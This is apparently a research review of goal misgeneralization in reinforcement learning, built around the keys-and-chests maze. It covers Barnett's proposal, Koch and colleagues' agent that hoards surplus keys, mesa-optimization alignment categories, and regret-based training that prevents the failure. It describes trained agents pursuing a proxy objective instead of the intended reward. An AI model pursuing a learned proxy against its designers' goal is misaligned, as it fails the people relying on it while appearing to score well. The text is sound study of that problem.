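The count of useful keys gives only part of the comparison, because an agent that collects all the keys still has to open the chests. Since every opened chest uses up one key, at the end of any episode

```
chests opened = keys picked up − keys still held
```

An agent that maximizes the number of keys it picks up will do well in training if it usually ends with few keys in hand. An agent that maximizes the number of keys it holds would avoid chests, because opening one uses up a key. It would earn no reward, so training would select against it. "Hoarding" is therefore a slightly misleading word for the proxy that fits Barnett's training levels, which is picking up keys rather than keeping them.

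An agent that collects keys crosses chests by accident more often when the maze has a higher density of chests. Suppose one open cell in ten contains a chest and the next key is ten steps away. If chests are placed independently, an agent that ignores them has a 65% chance of crossing at least one on the way (1 − 0.9¹⁰). For a 95% chance, about a quarter of the open cells would need to contain chests.

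An agent that misses a chest keeps its key and may cross another chest later, so it can still earn the reward. But at moderate chest densities, a pure key collector would end some training episodes with unused keys. An agent that also turned aside for nearby chests would score higher, so training should favor it. This pressure weakens as the game approaches Barnett's "nearly always".

Barnett also suggested limiting the number of steps in a training episode so that the agent almost never runs out of keys to collect. Without a limit, an agent that pursued only keys might collect them all and then stop, even though it still had keys and there were chests left to open. The lost reward would teach it to look for chests.

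Discounting complicates the count further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the best order for collecting keys and chests involves subtle trade-offs, since a short detour for a second key can delay the next chest but speed up the ones after it. If the agent opens m chests at steps s₁, s₂, …, sₘ, its return is

```
γ^(s₁ − 1) + γ^(s₂ − 1) + ... + γ^(sₘ − 1)
```

Suppose an agent holds one key in a corridor. One chest is four steps ahead, a second chest is one step beyond it, and another key is one step behind the agent. If the agent goes straight to the first chest and then returns for the key, it opens the chests at steps 4 and 15. If it fetches the key first, it opens them at steps 6 and 7. With γ at 0.99, the returns are about 1.84 and 1.89, so fetching the key first is better. Without the second chest, the same detour would lower the return from about 0.97 to 0.95.

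An agent whose only objective is to open chests may therefore carry several keys at once, so picking up a second key before using the first is not evidence of a proxy objective. The evidence has to come from detours for keys the agent could not need, which are those it collects when it already holds as many keys as there are chests left. Such detours are wasted under every discount factor below 1.

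### The larger maze and the two comparison agents

Barnett wanted the test to show that the agent was competent as well as misaligned. The test maze would be much larger than any in training and would contain many keys relative to chests. If the agent found its way around easily and collected many keys but opened few or no chests, Barnett would count this as a "malign failure". As with the green arrow, it would make sense to test the two changes separately, by also testing the agent in a small maze with the reversed proportions.

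Barnett proposed strengthening the evidence by comparing the trained agent with two hand-programmed agents. One follows the best policy for collecting keys, and the other the best policy for opening chests. If the trained agent behaves more like the key agent than the chest agent, Barnett would conclude that it learned the proxy.

This addition is useful because a raw score is hard to interpret. An agent that opens two chests out of five might be seeking keys, or seeking chests but navigating badly. The chest agent's score shows how many chests an agent could open in that maze, and the key agent's score shows how many it would open by accident. The invisible coin in CoinRun provides the same kind of baseline as the key agent's score.

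Barnett described the comparison as qualitative and did not say which features of behavior to compare. The number of opened chests could be a poor choice because, in a long enough episode, the key agent may cross all five chests while moving through the maze and match the chest agent's total. Detours for surplus keys and the time each chest is opened would distinguish the two agents better.

A trained agent could also resemble neither of them. If training favors an agent that seeks keys and turns aside for nearby chests, its behavior would fall between the two, and how close it came to each would depend on the layout. The comparison could still show that the agent overvalues keys, but not that it is a key maximizer.

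Other researchers received the proposal well. Vlad Mikulik, who co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", considered it one of the best suggestions so far because it was simple, easy to extend and would be a compelling example if it worked. However, he doubted that key collecting would be enough to reveal a mesa-optimizer. He thought a first version might need only keys and boxes on a grid, without the maze. Leaving out the maze would make the agent's choices easier to interpret but the demonstration less impressive, since crossing an open grid takes little skill.

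Rohin Shah, summarizing the proposal in the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought this environment was a great place to start. He liked the general pattern, in which the true objective is Y but the agent has to do X during training to get Y. He thought even 2019 systems were particularly likely to learn to pursue X competently in that situation. He had been less optimistic about the larger arrow maze.

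### What the agent can see

In a comment on the proposal, Nevan Wichers predicted that the experiment would be more likely to work if the agent saw only the five-by-five block of cells around it. The network would then need to remember where the agent had been, so Wichers suggested an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

If the agent can see the whole maze, Wichers argued, training can more easily discover a good policy: go to the nearest key, then to the nearest chest, and repeat. An agent that follows this rule also does well when keys are plentiful, because it goes for a chest as soon as it has a key. (The corridor example shows that the rule isn't always optimal, but it never leads the agent to stockpile keys.)

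With a five-by-five view, the agent has to explore. Its best policy in training is to pick up any key it sees and, if it has a key, to open any chest it sees. Wichers assumed that the layout would prevent the agent from getting two keys without seeing a chest in between. The agent would then have used its last key by the time it reached another, so always picking up visible keys would work very well. In the test, keys would keep coming into view, and the agent would probably keep collecting them instead of looking for chests. Wichers guessed that it would still open a chest if it saw one.

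The prediction that a narrow view would make key collecting more common is plausible, but a narrow view may also make key collecting weaker evidence of a wrong objective. An agent that sees only two cells in each direction can't tell how many chests remain. Even if its objective were only to open chests, it might reasonably pick up a key two steps away in case it needed one later. An agent that sees the whole maze has no such reason to collect a tenth key when only one chest is left.

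One way around this would be to start the agent with a key, halfway between a visible chest and another visible key. An agent that seeks chests should usually go to the chest first, since it can open the chest at once and come back for the other key. Wichers wanted results for both kinds of view, which would also show how much the hoarding depends on what the agent can observe.

### Side effects, instruments and the direction of the arrow

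Hubinger and colleagues' "Risks from Learned Optimization" had already sorted proxies by how they are causally connected to the base objective. It defines the categories for mesa-objectives, but the same distinctions apply to an objective an observer infers from behavior. An arrow here means that increasing the first quantity increases the second in the training environment.

```
side-effect alignment:     O_mesa → O_base
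instrumental alignment:    O_base → O_mesa
general proxy alignment:   O_mesa ← X → O_base
```

In side-effect alignment, pursuing the proxy directly advances the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. Sweeping cleans the floor, so the robot scores well in training. If it can later scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will do so in order to sweep again.

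In instrumental alignment, the robot advances the base objective because doing so helps it achieve its own objective. Suppose it maximizes the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner, and the easiest way to get dust during training is to vacuum the floor. It cleans well until it finds a better source of dust, such as the soil in a potted plant.

In the general case, a common cause, X, increases both O_mesa and O_base. A robot that wants O_mesa pursues X as a means to it, and O_base rises as a side effect. The other two categories are special cases in which X is one of the two objectives.

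Key collecting fits side-effect alignment best. Picking up a key makes it possible to open a chest, and in the training mazes it usually leads to opening one. Opening a chest does not help an agent collect keys, because it uses up a key and produces none. If the chests contained keys, an agent that pursued keys would have a reason to open them, and that would be instrumental alignment.

The example arguably also fits the general category. A key opens a chest only when the agent walks into one, and in training this happens partly because the agent's route between keys happens to cross chests. Touring the maze is then a common cause of both picking up keys and opening chests. With either category, the connection fails in the test because there are no longer enough chests to turn keys into rewards.

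The terminology is confusing because Langosco and colleagues list keys and chests under "instrumental goals", meaning that collecting keys is useful only as a means to opening chests. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses the word in the same ordinary sense, contrasting instrumental goals with terminal goals, which are ends in themselves. In instrumental alignment, however, the base objective is the means and the agent's own objective is the end. Collecting keys can therefore be an instrumental goal from the designer's point of view without being a case of instrumental alignment.

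Marklund and colleagues study a related mistake, in which the reward function mixes a person's instrumental goals with their terminal ones. They construct a simple example where even a slight mixture leads to very poor results by the person's true standard. A designer who gave Barnett's agent a small bonus for each key would be making this mistake. Barnett's reward contains no such bonus, so if the agent values keys for their own sake, the confusion arises in training.

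In the September 2019 proposal, Hubinger illustrated the instrumental case with a robot that should make a room clean but wants dirt in its dustpan. He wrote that cleaning the room causes more dirt to be in the pan. A commenter on the forum thought this was backwards, since putting dirt in the dustpan makes the room clean, which would make the dustpan a side-effect case like the keys.

The objection has some merit, depending on what "cleaning" means. If it means sweeping, it does put dirt in the pan. If it means the resulting state of the room, it does not, because sweeping causes both the clean floor and the dirt in the pan, which makes this the general case. The vacuum cleaner example in "Risks from Learned Optimization" has the same ambiguity. A clearer instrumental example would be a robot whose objective is to get electricity and which can recharge only when a sensor detects a clean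 floor, because the clean floor is then a means to its objective.

The commenter expected that the easiest failure to demonstrate would involve an agent that needs to do X to do Y and learns to value both highly. If X then becomes much easier, the agent does only X and ignores Y. The commenter had counted the dustpan as one example, and noticed just after writing that Barnett's environment was another.

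Whether the case is instrumental also affects how much a successful demonstration would establish. Hubinger expected instrumental cases to come later because they require a model that looks further ahead and plans how to reach its goal. A key collector needs no such foresight about the reward. It can go from key to key even if it has not learned that chests matter, and in training the chests will open along the way.

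## The agent trained where keys were scarce

Koch and colleagues trained an agent in their own version of Barnett's game. They described the experiment in their 2021 preprint and again in the 2022 revision, which lists Langosco first. In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the proxy had matched the reward perfectly during training. Collecting keys matched it only roughly, so the training levels gave the agent at least some evidence that the proxy and the reward were different.

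### From stealing a gem to opening chests

The researchers adapted Heist, a Procgen game in which the player steals a gem locked behind a network of locks. The game's documentation, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, describes locks in three colors and keys scattered around a maze. A level has at most three keys, which always come in the order blue, green, red, according to *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a study of an agent in the original game. Each key has its own lock, so the player never has to decide whether one more key is worth fetching.

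The adapted game has only keys and chests, and it follows Barnett's rules. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. Barnett had also wanted a much larger maze for the test, but Koch and colleagues describe changing only the proportions, so the size of the maze would not explain a poor result.

The researchers usually trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps with a discount factor of 0.999, and they mention no exception for this agent. A training run took about 30 hours on one GPU. The network's convolutional layers feed an actor, which chooses the next move, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Both are feedforward, and the network receives only the current frame of the game, so nothing carries over from one step to the next.

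The agent needs to know whether it is holding a key. Because it has no memory, it has to get this information from the screen, where the game draws the agent's keys in the top right corner. The image can therefore contain both keys still in the maze and keys the agent already has.

### What the agent did when keys were plentiful

In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although at most half of them could be useful. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory display, leaving one or more chests unopened.

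The accounts differ slightly on how many chests the agent left unopened until it had every key. The main text mentions only the last chest, while a caption in the 2021 preprint describes an agent that routinely collects every key before opening "any remaining chests". An agent could fit both descriptions if it opened some chests along the way. It could hardly avoid doing so if the adapted game kept Heist's method of generating mazes, Kruskal's algorithm, which normally leaves only one route between any two squares. An agent carrying a key would then open every chest on its route to the next key.

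Wichers had expected hoarding to be less likely if the agent could see the whole maze. Koch and colleagues don't mention any restriction on the agent's view, so their result suggests that hoarding doesn't require a limited view.

The trouble with the inventory makes sense given how the test levels differ from training. Suppose a test level has c chests and 2c keys. Once the agent has collected all the keys, at least c of them stay on display, however many chests it opens. Training had no such permanent row of keys, because the agent could use every key it found and empty the display.

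It is debatable whether this part of the behavior is goal misgeneralization. The agent still seems to pursue keys, but it no longer distinguishes a key it can reach from a picture of one it already has, which is closer to a capability failure.

### What the learning curve leaves open

The main quantitative evidence is a graph of the agent's average return during training, which is much lower on the many-keys levels than on the many-chests levels. Otherwise, Koch and colleagues rely on videos and a description of what the agent did. They don't report how often it collected all the keys or how many surplus keys it picked up, and they didn't run the two hand-programmed agents that Barnett had proposed. They also describe only one agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later found that changing the random seed could reverse an agent's choice between two objects, so it would be useful to know whether other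 seeds produce the same hoarding.

A lower return is hard to interpret without knowing the maximum the agent could have earned, which depends on whether keys or chests are scarcer and how many of the scarcer object there are. The researchers give the two-to-one ratios but not the number of objects in a level. The ratios alone don't determine the maximum, since all three rows below fit them.

| Training level | Test level | Most chests in training | Most chests in test |
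|---|---|---|---|
| 5 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 5 chests | 5 | 5 |
| 4 keys, 8 chests | 4 keys, 2 chests | 4 | 2 |
| 3 keys, 6 chests | 12 keys, 6 chests | 3 | 6 |

In the first row, a large drop in return would mean that the agent was doing something wrong. In the second, a perfect agent's return would fall by about half. In the third, even an unchanged return would be a poor result. The later version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing levels with three keys and ten chests to levels with ten keys and three chests, so an agent can open at most three chests in either.

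Running Barnett's chest-seeking agent on both kinds of level would have shown the highest achievable return even without the counts. Another option would be to train a second network on the many-keys levels and use its return as the standard, which would also account for the limits of what PPO can learn in this maze.

### How much hoarding costs

Koch and colleagues note that collecting the surplus keys first would lower the agent's discounted return. This is true, but at a discount factor of 0.999 the loss is small:

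```
0.999^50  ≈ 0.95
0.999^100 ≈ 0.90
0.999^693 ≈ 0.50
```

If the agent opens a chest 50 steps late, the chest keeps about 95% of its value, and at 100 steps late it keeps about 90%. It loses half its value only after a delay of almost 700 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, as in some of the earlier examples, it would lose half after 69 steps.

Suppose a test level has five chests, each worth one point. An agent that seeks only chests could open one every 20 steps. Collecting the surplus keys would take another 100 steps.

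| What the agent does | Steps at which it opens chests | Return | Share of the best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores surplus keys | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 4.72 | 100% |
| Collects them before the last chest | 20, 40, 60, 80, 200 | 4.63 | 98% |
| Collects them before any chest | 120, 140, 160, 180, 200 | 4.27 | 90% |
| Gets stuck at the display with one chest left | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 3.81 | 81% |
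| Gets stuck at the display with three chests left | 20, 40 | 1.94 | 41% |

Hoarding alone lowers this agent's return by 2% to 10%. It loses much more only if it leaves chests unopened, because it gets stuck or the episode ends while it is still collecting keys. If the researchers' graph shows the undiscounted sum of rewards, as learning curves usually do, a delay in opening chests would not lower the plotted return.

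So the much lower return in the test can't come mainly from opening chests late. Either the agent left many chests unopened, or the test levels had a lower maximum return, or both. The inventory problem would explain some unopened chests, but the researchers say it happened only occasionally. A count of the chests left at the end of each episode, along with the reason it ended, would settle this.

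These numbers also make the example less dramatic than CoinRun, where an agent that runs past the coin loses the whole reward. A key-collecting agent that eventually opens every chest scores nearly as high as possible. The experiment was meant to find out whether the agent pursues something the reward does not call for, and its behavior still shows that it does. But a designer who looked only at the score might not notice.

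The high discount factor may also have affected training. Fetching keys and chests in an inefficient order reduced the agent's return by only a few percent, so there was little pressure to improve the order. A lower discount factor would increase this pressure, but it would not teach the agent to leave surplus keys alone, because the training levels had none.

### Whether keys are a less sparse signal

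In the 2022 revision, Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because keys are "less sparse" than the intended objective and still correlate with it in training. A sparse reward arrives rarely, which makes it hard to learn from. The 2021 preprint already listed a sparse reward with a denser proxy among the conditions that make an agent more likely to learn the proxy.

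Under the rules of the game, keys can hardly be a denser signal than chests. Key pickups outnumber chest openings only by the number of keys the agent still holds at the end. A competent agent in a training level ends with none, so pickups and openings are equally common. The maze also contains fewer keys than chests.

The explanation is more plausible early in training, when the agent moves almost at random. It might pick up two keys in an episode but open only one chest before time runs out. Even then, the difference should be modest because chests are twice as common as keys, so an agent that has just found a key will probably reach a chest before another key.

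Another difficulty is that the agent never receives a reward for picking up a key, and a frequent event doesn't help it learn unless the event affects training. In PPO, picking up a key could affect training through the critic. Once the critic has learned that a reward usually follows when the agent holds a key, its estimate rises as soon as the agent picks one up. Much like a reward, an unexpected rise in this estimate makes the action that led to it more likely.

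The training settings give an idea of how much this could matter. Besides the discount factor, PPO here uses a second factor of 0.95, which reduces the credit an action gets for later surprises. A surprise t steps after the action counts with a weight of

```
(0.999 × 0.95)^t      t = 0:   1.00
                      t = 20:  0.35
                      t = 50:  0.07
```

If the agent opens a chest 20 steps after picking up the key, a surprise at the chest counts about a third as much toward the pickup as a surprise at the pickup itself. On this account, keys provide an earlier signal than chests, rather than a less sparse one. This version of the explanation is more plausible, but no one tested it in this experiment.

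The scarcity of keys could also explain the result, even if sparsity played no part. Keys limited the score in training, so an agent could score well by planning its route around them. Koch and colleagues similarly point out that, with chests plentiful, the agent could concentrate on looking for keys.

An experiment could separate the effects of timing and scarcity by varying the distance between keys and chests while keeping their numbers fixed. If the early signal matters, agents trained in mazes where chests are far from keys should hoard more. If only scarcity matters, distance should make little difference, but training with equal numbers of keys and chests should reduce hoarding.

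Researchers could also check whether the critic's estimate rises when the agent picks up a key it can't use. Koch and colleagues made a comparable check in CoinRun, using 950 images. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through the wall at the end, where the critic's estimate was highest, it kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, so the actor was not simply following the critic. Evidence that the critic overvalues surplus keys would support the timing explanation, but the actor might still be collecting them for another reason.

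### Other descriptions of the same behavior

Koch and colleagues describe the learned objective as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". They mean this as a useful summary of the agent's behavior and do not claim to have demonstrated mesa-optimization. Several other summaries fit what they observed.

One forum reader suggested that the agent collects all the keys and then opens all the chests. A network without memory could follow this two-stage plan by going to a key whenever it sees one and otherwise going to a chest. This rule would also explain the trouble with the inventory, because a network that treats a key displayed there as one in the maze would never move on to the chests. The phrase "before opening the last chest" slightly favors this reading, since it implies that the agent usually went on to open that chest.

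The agent might instead value both keys and chests, and choose between them based on distance. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger found that agents in another simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that their choice of goal was often inexplicable. A mixture is therefore a reasonable guess for the key collector too, though its environment is different.

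The agent may instead go to whatever is nearest, without comparing the number of keys it holds with the number of chests left. This would have worked well in training, where every key had a chest. In the test it would look like a preference for keys, because there are more keys than chests. Suppose a level has ten keys and five chests. The agent goes to a key when it has none, and otherwise each remaining object is equally likely to be the nearest. It would then collect all ten keys before opening the last chest in about 38% of such levels.

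This is why the missing hoarding rate matters. If the agent collected all the keys first in 40% of such levels, this habit could explain the result, but a rate of 90% would rule that out. The word "routinely" suggests a high rate but doesn't specify it.

Three small test levels would distinguish between these interpretations. In the first, the agent has several keys and none are left in the maze. In the other two, the agent has enough keys for every chest and must choose between objects in opposite directions.

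| Reading | Only chests left in the maze | Chest 5 steps away, key 20 steps away | Key 5 steps away, three adjacent chests starting 8 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects keys, sometimes visits chests | Leaves some chests unopened | Key first | Key first |
| Collects all keys, then opens chests | Opens every chest | Key first | Key first |
| Values keys and chests equally | Opens every chest | Chest first | Chests first |
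| Goes to whatever is nearest | Opens every chest | Chest first | Key first |

An agent that values both keys and chests may value one more than the other, and the experimenter can estimate the balance by moving the objects. In the middle test, going to the key first delays the chest by 40 steps, while going to the chest first delays the key by only 10. An agent that plans well would therefore go to the key first only if it valued a key more than about four times as much as a chest. An agent that kept choosing the key no matter how far away it was would be hard to distinguish from one that collects all the keys first.

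The agent could also be misreading the inventory display, in combination with any of these. Moving the display to another corner would test this. If the agent follows the pictures to their new place, it is mistaking them for keys it can collect. If it still heads for the top right, it has probably learned something about that corner, much as the mouse did in the cheese maze. Erasing the display would be a worse test because the network also uses the display to detect whether it has a key, so without it the agent might stop looking for chests too.

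## Keys and chests rebuilt to test a different way of training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the keys-and-chests game in 2025. They wanted to know whether an agent would still overvalue keys if a few of its training levels had more keys than it needed, and whether a training method that searches for such levels could prevent this.

### The new version of the game

The maze is a 13-by-13 grid, and each cell has a 25% chance of being a wall. The level generator places a mouse, up to 10 keys and up to 10 chests in the free cells. It doesn't check that the mouse can reach them all, so walls may enclose some of the keys. The rules are otherwise close to Barnett's. In a level with k keys and c chests, the episode ends once the mouse has opened min(k, c) chests, or after 128 steps.

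The network receives five grids of zeros and ones, which mark the walls, the mouse, the unopened chests, the keys in the maze and the keys the mouse is carrying. The 2022 agent sometimes seemed to confuse carried keys with keys in the maze, which is less likely here because carried keys have their own grid. The agent also sees the whole maze, so it has the information to work out how many more keys it could use.

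Abdel Sadek and colleagues write the proxy down as a second reward function:

```
reward:  1 per chest
proxy:   (1 − η) per key  +  η per chest,   with 0 < η < 1
```

They use the proxy only to classify levels and interpret what the agents do, never for training. The proxy rewards chests as well as keys, so it is closer to the 2022 description of an agent that collects keys and sometimes visits chests than to Barnett's pure key collector.

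### Levels with three keys and levels with ten

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the reward, so training on it can't discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy perfectly. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best achievable return.

The keys-and-chests levels fit these definitions only roughly. With 3 keys and 10 chests, a mouse pursuing the proxy collects keys somewhat earlier than is ideal but still goes to the chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these levels approximately non-distinguishing. With 10 keys and 3 chests, pursuing the proxy usually means long detours for surplus keys, so most of these levels are distinguishing. One exception is a level where all 10 keys lie on the shortest route through the chests. The researchers ignore such exceptions when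 they count distinguishing levels and go only by the numbers of keys and chests.

### The regret of a detour

In symbols, the regret of a policy π on a level L is

```
G(π; L) = max over π′ of V(π′; L)  −  V(π; L)
```

Suppose a level has 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse picks up three keys on the way to a junction, which it reaches at step 6. The right corridor has chests 4, 8 and 12 steps from the junction. The left corridor is a dead end with six more keys, and going to its end and back takes 40 steps. Walls enclose the tenth key. The discount factor is 0.999, as in the experiments.

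| What the mouse does | Steps at which it opens chests | Return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the chests | 10, 14, 18 | 2.96 | 0 |
| Fetches the six surplus keys first | 50, 54, 58 | 2.85 | 0.12 |
| Opens two chests, then keeps trying to reach the enclosed key | 10, 14 | 1.98 | 0.98 |

If the proxy values keys and chests equally, the best plan under it is to fetch the six keys first. As in the 2022 game, the delay reduces the return only slightly, by 4%.

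### Training on the average and training on the worst cases

The standard method in these experiments is domain randomization, which trains on a fixed mix of levels in which a fraction α have surplus keys and the rest have scarce keys. Each round of PPO generates a new batch of levels from the mix, runs the current policy on them and adjusts the policy to raise the average return.

If one level in a hundred resembles the example above, fetching the surplus keys lowers the average return by about 0.001, out of a maximum of nearly 3. Even missing a whole chest on each of these levels would lower it by only about 0.01, and an agent could gain as much by slightly improving its routes on the other 99.

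The alternative adds an adversary, a program that selects levels where the current policy has high regret. The simpler version, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 levels and works as follows:

1. Generate new levels from the same mix, run the policy on them without training, and estimate its regret on each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret in the store.
3. Train the policy with PPO on levels from the store and update their regret estimates.

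A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes twelve small random edits, such as adding a wall or moving a key, to the levels it has just used for training. It keeps the edited levels if their regret is high enough. In the main experiments, these edits never change the number of keys or chests, so ACCEL can make many variants of a surplus-key level once it has one, but it can't turn a scarce-key level into a surplus-key level.

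A hoarding policy has a regret of 0.12 on the example level, no matter how rarely the generator produces such levels. A scarce-key level that the agent already plays well has a regret near zero, so the adversary keeps the surplus-key level and the agent trains on it repeatedly. Once the agent stops making the detour, the level's regret falls and other levels can replace it in the store.

Selecting levels with low returns would work less well than selecting levels with high regret. If every key is behind a wall, all policies score zero and the agent has nothing to learn. An adversary that minimizes return would favor that level, but one that maximizes regret gains nothing by selecting it, because the regret is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimizes return, and the agents trained with it performed poorly even on levels with scarce keys.

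### The theoretical guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare the two training objectives mathematically, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. They assume that training finds a policy whose objective value is within a small margin ε of the best possible. The share of C-distinguishing levels is α in training and rises to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

If α is no larger than ε, maximizing the average return can produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. Such a policy π can satisfy

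```
V(π; training)   ≥  best possible − α
V(π; deployment) <  best possible − β·C
```

The first line holds because failures on rare distinguishing levels barely lower the average. Training may therefore produce this policy, but the theorem can't be used to tell how likely that is because it leaves out the network's inductive biases. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) is similar but more general: training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may result in goal misgeneralization.

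The other objective is minimax regret, which means minimizing the policy's highest regret on any mix of levels. Because the policy can see the whole level, a single policy could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum is therefore within ε of the best possible return on any mix of levels, including the one in deployment.

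This guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The adversary can choose any level the agent might meet in deployment, and it finds the mix with the highest regret. If it only comes close, the bound gets worse by a corresponding amount.
- The reward is correct on distinguishing levels as well as on ordinary ones.
- The agent can see everything relevant about the level. If it can't, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee is weaker.

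The last assumption would fail for the five-by-five view that Wichers suggested. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe a related problem in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Once an agent reaches the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the adversary selects only levels where the agent cannot improve further, and learning stagnates even if it could still improve on other levels. They propose a refined objective that lets learning continue.

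The guarantee for minimax regret follows almost directly from the definition, since low regret on every level means good performance on every level. But coming within ε of the best result on every level is much harder than doing so on average, so the theorems don't show that regret-based training would work better in practice.

### How rare the surplus-key levels could be

The researchers varied the share of levels with surplus keys from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They trained each agent for 400 million steps and tested it on 256 levels with 10 keys and 3 chests.

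With domain randomization, the agents misgeneralized until about 10% of the training levels had surplus keys. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in about 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure. If each training round uses 256 new levels, as the settings suggest, a full run covers about 3 million. An agent trained with surplus keys in 1% of levels would have played about 31,000 such levels and still misgeneralized.

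ACCEL did far better when it could calculate regret exactly. It prevented misgeneralization at every nonzero share the researchers tested, down to 0.001%. At that share, by the same estimate, the generator would have produced only about 31 surplus-key levels in the whole run, so ACCEL depended on making edited copies of them.

To check that low scores came from pursuing the proxy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured how many keys the mouse carried on average. It can use at most three in the test levels, so carrying more suggests that it collects too many. The mouse carried more keys where the return was lower. The same agents performed well on levels with scarce keys, which is further evidence against a capability failure. Only the group trained solely on surplus-key levels did worse when keys were scarce.

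The paper's other two environments are the cheese maze and a maze where the cheese usually sits on a dish. Domain randomization needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing in the cheese maze, but only about 1% in the dish maze.

### When the best score is unknown

The exact calculation is possible because the game is small. With three keys and ten chests, there are 6 orders for the keys, 720 ways to choose and order three chests, and 5 ways to combine the two sequences so that the mouse always has a key when it opens a chest. A program can compare all 21,600 resulting plans. The number is the same with ten keys and three chests. A designer will rarely have such a program for a more complicated task.

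The researchers therefore also tested an estimate that needs no knowledge of the game. It is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level minus the current policy's average return on that level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in keys and chests. Keys and chests was also the only one of the three environments where the adversary did not select distinguishing levels at a higher rate than the generator produced them.

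Invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Level | Best possible return | Best return so far | Current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.96 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 2.06 | 0.10 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.95 | 2.90 | 2.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The agent has never scored well on the surplus-key level, so its low score there counts in the estimate as a sign that the level is difficult. The scarce-key level looks more useful for training, although the agent has much less to gain there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly explain that high returns are unlikely to occur by chance when there are only three chests, and that ACCEL's greater flexibility seems to have made the bias more harmful.

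This is a serious limitation because the estimate works worst where the agent makes the same mistake every time. The researchers suggest training a separate network to estimate the best achievable return, which could help only if that network doesn't learn the same mistake.

### Which features an agent comes to value

Regret measures how much reward an agent loses by pursuing a proxy, but it doesn't predict which proxy the agent will learn. Brown and Young studied which proxies agents learn in their mazes with colored shapes. Besides the 12 agents trained on a single goal, they trained others on two goals in sequence, some with a distractor present, for a total of 298 agents. They then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per pair.

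The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even among objects they had never seen before. For each agent, Brown and Young used the Elo system from chess to score each object, fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

Features that appeared only in the first goal also generally kept much of their value after the second stage of training. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds.

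Brown and Young built a simple model to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. Each object is a list of features, x, with a 1 for its color, a 1 for its shape and 0 for everything else. A fitted table, M, describes how much training on one feature raises the value of another. If all values start at zero and the agent trains fully on a goal g, then

```
value of x / value of g = (x · M g) / (g · M g)
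```

After training on a red cross, the fitted table gives a blue cross about 63% of the goal's value and a red ring about 25%. After training on a red diamond, it gives a blue diamond about 42% and a red ring about 47%. The model reproduces the difference between the cross and diamond agents, though less sharply.

Across all agents, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in about 88% of the clear comparisons. A version that considered only the most recent goal was right in 77%. A version that ignored the order of the goals was right in 87%, so most of the benefit came from knowing which goals the agent had trained on at any point. The study used one type of network and one training algorithm.

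In the model, training with a distractor lowers the value of the distractor's features, and the effect is stronger the more often the agent chooses the distractor. Without a distractor, training only adjusts values toward the current goal. Distinguishing levels play a similar role in keys and chests, because the agent does worse in them if it pursues the proxy. This suggests that an agent trained first on levels with scarce keys might keep overvaluing keys until it meets levels where collecting them wastes time. Brown and Young did not test anything like this, and their model gives each object a fixed value, while a key's usefulness depends on how many keys the agent already has.

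### What the rebuilt game adds to the 2022 result

The new experiments make some explanations of the 2022 agent's low score less likely. Agents trained on enough surplus-key levels did well on the same kind of test where others failed, so neither a lower maximum score nor a network too weak for the task can explain the failures in this version. The results are also averages over several random seeds, and because carried keys appear in a separate grid, the agents are unlikely to have failed by confusing them with an inventory display. These points apply directly only to the new game, but they make it more plausible that the earlier agent also overvalued keys.

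The experiments don't show which rule the agents follow. An agent that goes to the nearest useful object would also carry too many keys when keys are plentiful. Under the assumptions of the earlier five-chest example, it would collect nearly eight of the ten keys before opening the third chest. The average number of keys carried therefore can't distinguish this rule from a preference for keys. The experiments also don't show whether agents overvalue keys because of scarcity or because of the early signal from keys, since the researchers didn't vary the distance between keys and chests.

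Regret-based training doesn't require the designer to know the proxy in advance, but the designer must still be able to generate levels where pursuing it reduces reward. If the training mix has no levels with surplus keys and the edits preserve the numbers of keys and chests, the adversary has no such levels to select. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that ACCEL can prevent misgeneralization even without such levels in the mix, if its edits can create them. In keys and chests, the edit that did this made either keys or chests scarce with equal probability, so the designers had already included the test condition in the training method.

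A designer can sometimes meet this requirement easily without anticipating hoarding. If a generator chose the numbers of keys and chests independently, each from 1 to 10 with equal probability, 45% of its levels would have more keys than chests. But if the designer assumed keys would always be scarce and built the generator to match, the adversary could not correct that assumption.

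## What was found inside networks that solve mazes

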